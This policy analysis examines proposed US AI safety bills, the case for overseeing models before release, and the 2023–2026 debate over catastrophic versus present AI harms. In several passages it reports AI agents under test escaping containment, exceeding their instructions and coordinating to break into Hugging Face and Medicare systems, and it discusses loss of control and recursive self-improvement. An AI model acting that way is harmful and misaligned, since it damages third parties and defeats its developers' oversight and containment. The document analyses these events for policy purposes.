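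The MONITOR Act has the strictest check at release, and Hashim and colleagues think it would effectively put the administration's current practice into law. But a release licence on its own would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Schiff seems to want oversight to begin before release. In September he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and said that only legislation could make every company accept them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

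The SAFE AI Act reaches furthest into a company. Government evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it. CAISI could make a company set and keep limits on how fast its models' abilities grow or on what goes into building them. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI without having to prove carelessness. That would depend on how the final text defines liability.

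Even this bill doesn't fully fit the summer's incidents. The models escaped while companies were testing them, so a rule requiring a test before internal use would have applied just as things went wrong. Subramanyam's idea of containment rules addresses this more directly, because the rules would cover the test environment itself. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would help later. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut a system down, to report incidents and to preserve the records investigators need, according to Lieu's office.

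The main weakness of the SAFE AI Act is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other provisions, including most of the duties on companies, would not take effect until 18 months after the president signed it. As recently as 18 months before the draft appeared, the experts advising California described the evidence on AI-aided hacking as unclear.

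It could also take much longer than that to pass. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then be in the majority, which should help all three proposals in committee. Trump would still have to sign any bill, though, and he has said he wants companies to police themselves. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Maloy's case for outside checks, which may appeal to more Republicans. She says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, and she wants to leave room for Utah to write its own rules.

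In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Such a bill would be hard to reconcile with the compulsory outside tests that Anthropic's chief executive called for in June.

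### Why act before release

The argument from accidents has the most evidence. Agents under test broke into Hugging Face and Medicare, and neither could have protected itself by declining to buy the product. The damage so far has been limited, which makes this a good time to write rules, but it also means that these incidents are no guide to how bad a later one would be.

A second reason to oversee development is that a model's weights can be stolen before release. The thief gets everything an open release would provide, perhaps including a version not yet trained to refuse harmful requests. A July bill, announced in Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), would let companies and researchers share more information about a related problem, foreign distillation attacks. But distillation uses a model's answers, so it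 mainly threatens models that outsiders can already query. A rule to protect unreleased models has to cover the company's own security, such as who can copy the weights and whether anyone would notice.

The most far-reaching argument for overseeing development is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and its staff use it to help build a successor, which is ready in June. If the company releases the January model in June, the government reviews a model that is no longer the company's most capable. The faster research goes, the further the review falls behind. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems do all the work of designing better ones, and a company might build several generations of models between two releases.

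Nobody knows whether that extreme is close. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies took it seriously enough in July to ask for ways to control the pace, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model. A modest response is to measure progress toward it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, one of its sponsors. This would give the government some warning if the pace jumped, without requiring it to decide in advance how much automation is too much. Companies could supply most of the figures from records they already keep, such as how much of their code AI writes and how much computing power each project uses.

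### Why hold back

The most practical objection is that nobody has good enough tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important parts of OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* uses the same fact to argue for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests. Competing firms might well invent better tests than one agency would, but until they do, private verifiers will also lack good enough tests.

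Unfinished models are harder to test than finished ones. A model that fails a hacking test in March may pass it in April after more training, so a single early result soon goes out of date. If regulators act on weak tests, they will stop some harmless models and let some dangerous ones through.

This objection is weaker against some duties than others. A company needs an accurate forecast of a model's abilities to justify blocking internal use on safety grounds, but not to seal a test environment properly, limit who can copy the weights, keep logs or tell a victim about a break-in. Congress could therefore require those last four measures now and phase in restrictions on internal use as tests improve, though none of the three main bills divides the duties quite that way.

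The burden of requiring government approval before internal use depends largely on what counts as a new model. Developers save many versions during training and adjust them repeatedly afterwards. If every version needed approval before an employee could use it, research could move only as fast as inspectors reviewed new versions. This would also slow safety research, which often requires access to the newest model. If only the first version needed approval, a company could change it substantially afterwards. Regulators could require a new check only after a large increase in training or ability, but they would have to keep revising the threshold.

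Supporters of the Kill Switch Act think some controls would save companies money. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release them sooner and win customers in riskier fields. The argument is plausible for a shutdown control, which customers may also want, but much less convincing for a limit on the pace of research, which would mostly benefit people who are not customers.

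Government evaluators inside a company would learn how it trains its models and where its security is weak, and each additional person with that knowledge is another target for spies. Companies therefore have a fair case for keeping some findings confidential, and the July FRONTIER Act allowed them to remove trade secrets and security details from public reports. But if a company and its inspectors both keep their findings secret, the public has to trust that the inspectors are doing their job. Publishing the number of inspections, the kinds of problems found and how long each repair took would reveal little that a thief could use.

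The remaining objection is that a regulator able to limit how fast abilities grow could decide what a company's scientists may try to discover, while product review only covers what the company may sell. The limit would also be hard to define, because there is no agreed measure of an AI model's overall ability. Officials could measure computing power instead, but that has the same weakness as the EU's threshold.

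The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "due process", and the details of that process will matter more for unreleased models than for public products. When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic could respond in public, and other companies could test whether their own models posed the same danger. If officials halted work on a model that only its developer had seen, almost no one else could judge whether the officials were right. The company would need a quick hearing before a judge who could see the secret evidence, with independent technical advisers.

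## How catastrophic risks and present harms competed for policy attention

The federal bills of late 2026 deal mainly with hacking and loss of control. In 2023, many researchers thought these dangers were too speculative to deserve much government attention when AI was already causing documentable harm. Some wanted governments to address the largest dangers first, and others wanted them to address both kinds of risk at once.

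### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signatories feared "powerful digital minds" that even their creators could not reliably control. They also wanted new regulators, audits, liability for harm and watermarks on AI-made content. More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter.

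The letter cited a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and its listed authors objected to the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) listed harms they thought the letter ignored: exploited workers, data taken without permission, large amounts of fake media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

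Gebru and colleagues went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because it mentioned propaganda and job losses, and they agreed with its request for watermarks. But their complaint about priorities was fair, because a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would not have affected any product already in use.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but none of Meta's leaders did. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and Representative Ted Lieu, who later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the centre's *Statement on AI Risk*, the statement was short so that people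 could more easily voice concern about the most severe risks. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that the world should prepare for extinction risks while it grappled with immediate ones such as misinformation.

The journal *Nature* replied in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called stories about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) "fearmongering". A month earlier, the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* had argued that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI already affects.

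### One set of tools for both

Some researchers rejected the choice between addressing catastrophic risks and addressing present harms. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME article that August, Brauner and Chan argued that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Even the institute behind the pause letter changed its emphasis. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in an open letter on "both present harms and emerging threats", which called for three US policies, including AI licensing.

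Research on the two kinds of risk overlaps more than the public dispute implies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines work in AI ethics, which mostly studies injustice and tangible harm, and in AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate dangers from more capable models. Researchers in both communities worry about secrecy, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that AI safety should cover bias and privacy as well as terrorism and uncontrolled agents, and should judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits.

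Several oversight tools address both catastrophic risks and present harms. An incident report can describe a chatbot that encouraged self-harm or an agent that broke into a hospital's computers. Outside auditors and protected whistleblowers are useful in either case. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a California proposal to protect children by requiring yearly risk assessments and independent audits of companion chatbots. Each house of the legislature passed its own version in May 2026. Campaigners had first demanded similar checks for frontier models.

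Policies for catastrophic risks and present harms overlap only in part. An audit for racial bias would not show whether a model can help make a weapon, and a law that covers only models above a size threshold misses a small program that rejects job applicants. The communities concerned with each problem can also want opposite things. Open weights let outsiders study a model for bias, but they also remove the developer's power to stop someone from misusing it.

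Critics of extinction warnings often conflate three claims: that the warnings distract the public from present harm, that they use up legislators' time and money, and that they serve AI companies. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence on them is quite different.

### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments to test whether warnings about AI's existential risks distract the public from its immediate harms, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits.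 The fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how far reading about existential risks shifted the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

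| Rating | Study 1, February 2024 (3,000 people) | Study 2, May 2024 (3,000 people) | Study 3, June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

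The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harm too. The only result that supports the critics, a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger Study 3. In every group of Study 3, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

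This is good evidence against the simple version of the claim, but weaker evidence about attention, which is limited. A participant can rate both risks eight out of ten, but an editor has to choose which one to put on the front page. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigners' warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and do not see how the warnings relate to their own lives. Concern rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If extinction warnings barely hold people's attention, they are unlikely to be drawing much of it away from other issues.

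### Legislators' time and money

Laws are a more direct test of what governments attended to. Of 13 main measures since 2023, seven deal wholly or mostly with catastrophic risk, three with present harm and three with both:

| Date | Measure | Main risk | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Both | ChatGPT and GPT-4; the extinction statement seven weeks earlier |
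| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Both | The same, and the companies' commitments |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit declaration | Mostly catastrophic | Forecasts by researchers and companies |
| December 2023 | Agreement on the EU AI Act | Both | ChatGPT's popularity |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Catastrophic | Forecasts and company promises |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act | Present | Sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls and of Taylor Swift |
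| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Catastrophic | The veto of SB 1047 and an expert report |
| October 2025 | California's SB 243 | Present | The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic | SB 53 |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Catastrophic (hacking) | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 2026 | EU ban on "nudify" tools | Present | The Grok scandal |
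| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophic | The California and New York laws |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Catastrophic | Break-ins by AI agents |

The measures aimed only at present harm all followed cases with identifiable victims, while until 2026 those on catastrophic risk followed forecasts, promises or other lawmakers' bills. Neither kind of measure seems to have stopped the other from passing. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks apart.

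The best-known AI measures deal with catastrophic risk more often than AI laws as a whole do. American states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes and two with the safety of frontier models. Bills show a similar pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted 210 bills that could affect private companies and put 2.9% under frontier models, compared with 11.7% under automated decisions and other high-risk uses.

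The balance was much the same in 2026. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, including 14 on companion chatbots. Only the Illinois legislature had passed a full frontier bill. A count of laws does not measure the effort spent on each, and SB 1047 probably took more of Newsom's time than any ten bills on deepfakes.

Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, a present harm. Extinction warnings are a poor explanation for this collapse, which seems to have resulted from business opposition, federal pressure and attention to other present harms. Businesses had fought Colorado's law over its cost, and the Trump administration opposed the legal theory behind such rules. The president's December 2025 order against state AI laws also made exceptions for child safety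 and data centres, which Brennen thinks may have steered states towards those subjects.

Before that, state officials had paid little attention to catastrophic risks. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports, while about 16% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm (the article's text says 13%). None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research papers the team used for comparison. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than any of its risks.

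In Washington, promises about AI's future may have drawn more attention away from present harms than threats did. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Three ideas recurred: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must stay ahead. Company representatives introduced these ideas and senators repeated them, often without the original caveats. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, took the dangers seriously but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."

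Leach classes ten of the witnesses as working at least partly in the technology industry. That is either about half or nearly two-thirds of them, because the study gives the total as both 21 and 16. Leach read the testimony for its themes and did not measure how long anyone spent on each risk. Two of the hearings, on journalism and election deepfakes, were entirely about harm already under way.

The largest study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), covers 684 federal AI documents, both proposed and adopted, from January 2020 to January 2026. It used a language model to score how fully each document treated 24 kinds of risk. Security, robustness (whether a system works reliably) and governance failures received the most coverage. Environmental harm, the devaluing of human work, and dangers from many agents acting together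 received the least. The neglected subjects include both present harms and a danger that most people would have called futuristic until a few months later, when AI agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face.

Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the views of 272 experts. The experts rated finance and health care as highly vulnerable, but the documents covered them less than national security and public administration. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the study leaves out general laws that already regulate banks and hospitals closely. The study also measures what documents discuss rather than staff or budgets, where spending on one risk leaves less for another. It therefore provides good evidence against the claim about legislators when it comes to laws, but little evidence about how resources are divided.

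### Whose interests the warnings served

Critics have suggested several ways companies might gain from warnings about their own products. A company that says its model could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. Strict rules could keep out smaller rivals. A regulator busy with hypothetical disasters might also have less time for lawsuits over copyright or bias.

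*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) checks each causal step in such arguments. It attributes the big companies' current prominence to the power and resources they already had. It also finds that recent corporate statements show strong concern about immediate harms, because those harms damage a brand. It concludes that talk of the future could still distract people if a company kept it very abstract and explicitly played down what was happening now.

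OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, which would have turned a warning about catastrophe into a binding rule. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that such risks were a matter for Congress and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported the bill, as did Hinton and Bengio.

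Altman and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had signed the extinction statement, yet their companies opposed SB 1047, the best-known bill meant to prevent a catastrophe. So did Meta, whose leaders had not signed. OpenAI and Google would have had good reason to support the bill if the statement had been a plan to obtain strict rules that would crush smaller competitors. A more modest cynical reading is still possible, in which a general warning requires nothing of a company, makes it look responsible, and leaves it free to fight any particular rule. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as high-risk.

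Calls for a pause can also benefit the leading developer's rivals. Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause above the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 would mainly have stopped OpenAI while others caught up. Musk signed the pause letter the same month he incorporated xAI, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute that wrote it. None of this shows why he signed, and many other signatories were academics with no company to promote.

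AI companies have differing interests in how people talk about risk, and by 2026 they and their backers were spending heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

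The argument about small rivals has some support from startups. Engine, a startup advocacy group, complains in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that the template shared by California, New York and Illinois may suit the largest developers while still affecting startups that build on those developers' models. These effects are indirect, because the laws impose their full duties only on large developers.

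Anthropic's warnings also hurt the company. On 10 June 2026 its chief executive wrote that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable", according to Just Security. Two days later the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its newest models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute criticised the government's action but said that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington".

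Warnings about catastrophic risk helped companies in some situations and hurt them in others. They help a company most when they lead to a rule it already meets, as was largely true of SB 53. That is a good reason to read a company's proposals closely, but it doesn't reduce the danger itself.

### Four California bills

It is tempting to conclude from SB 1047 that legislators will not act on catastrophes that have not happened. The catastrophe bill failed, while the Take It Down Act passed the House almost unanimously and SB 243 became law with few votes against it. But SB 1047 also passed easily, by about three to one in each house. It failed because the governor vetoed it. Newsom decided on four bills that allow a better comparison:

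| | Mainly plans, notices and reports | Could have kept a product from its users |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53: signed | SB 1047: vetoed |
| Present harm to children | SB 243: signed | AB 1064: vetoed |

The outcomes of these four bills can be predicted perfectly from how much each could restrict a product, but not at all from the kind of risk it addressed. Four decisions by one governor are a small sample, but New York fits the same pattern, since Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiators removed its ban on releasing dangerous models. The Take It Down Act is severe, but mainly towards people who publish the images, and large technology companies supported it.

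The kind of risk a bill addresses affects which politicians will support it. Brennen found that eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed companion-chatbot or similar laws in the first half of 2026. The three states with full frontier laws all have Democratic governors and legislatures. Both parties have a reason to act after a child dies, but they must first be persuaded to take a forecast seriously.

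### When forecasts became incidents

In 2026 some of the forecast risks appeared on a small scale. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, and AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computers. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count such risks as documented. They now want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, though no such AI exists yet.

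The incidents made the two camps harder to separate. Hugging Face suffered an actual break-in, which counts as present harm. The break-in is also evidence about loss of control, because nobody had told the agents to attack the company. By September, consumer and family groups that usually campaign about products already in use were asking the Senate to require examination of unreleased models.

Officials changed course more visibly than the public did. In February 2025 Vice President Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety", but 16 months later his administration had arranged to see models before release. Public worry was already high in 2023. That year the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, reported by Bommasani and colleagues, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and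 38% were optimistic or excited.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published in October found that 64% of adults, and most people in each party, thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differ too much from those asked in 2023 to show a trend, but a large majority was uneasy both before and after the incidents. Public fear alone therefore cannot explain why the government acted in 2026 and not earlier. Officials more likely acted because they now had specific flaws to fix in the software that banks, hospitals and the government itself were running.

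### What remains unproven

Sceptics reply that none of this shows AI escaping human control for good. El Louadi (2025) notes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the best-known extinction arguments hold only if AI starts improving itself rapidly, becomes far more capable than people, and then acts against them with lethal results. The agents of 2026 exceeded their instructions, but the damage was limited and the companies went on running and selling their models. A program that breaks out of a badly sealed test is evidence of poor containment, but it is still several steps from being a machine that nobody can switch off.

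That is a fair reading of the incidents, but it applies much less to hacking, where the ability itself has now been documented. It is harder to say how much proof a government needs before it acts. Bommasani and colleagues count predictions, simulations and deliberate attacks on a model as evidence, alongside observed harm. Price and Connelly argue that the standard should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a failing heart is so much worse than doing an unnecessary blood test. Criminal courts demand more proof and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

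The reasoning can be put as a rule. A precaution is worth taking when

reduction in the chance of disaster × cost of the disaster > cost of the precaution

If a disaster would cost $1 billion, a reporting rule that lowers its yearly chance from 2% to 1% would save $10 million a year on average. The rule would be worth having if it cost companies $5 million, even though the disaster will probably not happen in the next ten years. A six-month pause in training would cost the industry many billions, so a government would need to expect a much larger disaster or a much larger reduction in risk to justify it.

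Sceptics distrust this rule most when the disaster is extinction, because the loss is so large that the rule would justify almost any precaution, however weak the evidence for the probability. Price and Connelly suggest commercial aviation as a very rough guide to the most risk anyone should accept, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Airlines can calculate that figure because millions of flights land safely every month and investigators study the few that do not. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for loss of control over AI, so governments have to choose precautions by judgement, and the less burdensome ones are much easier to defend than a pause.
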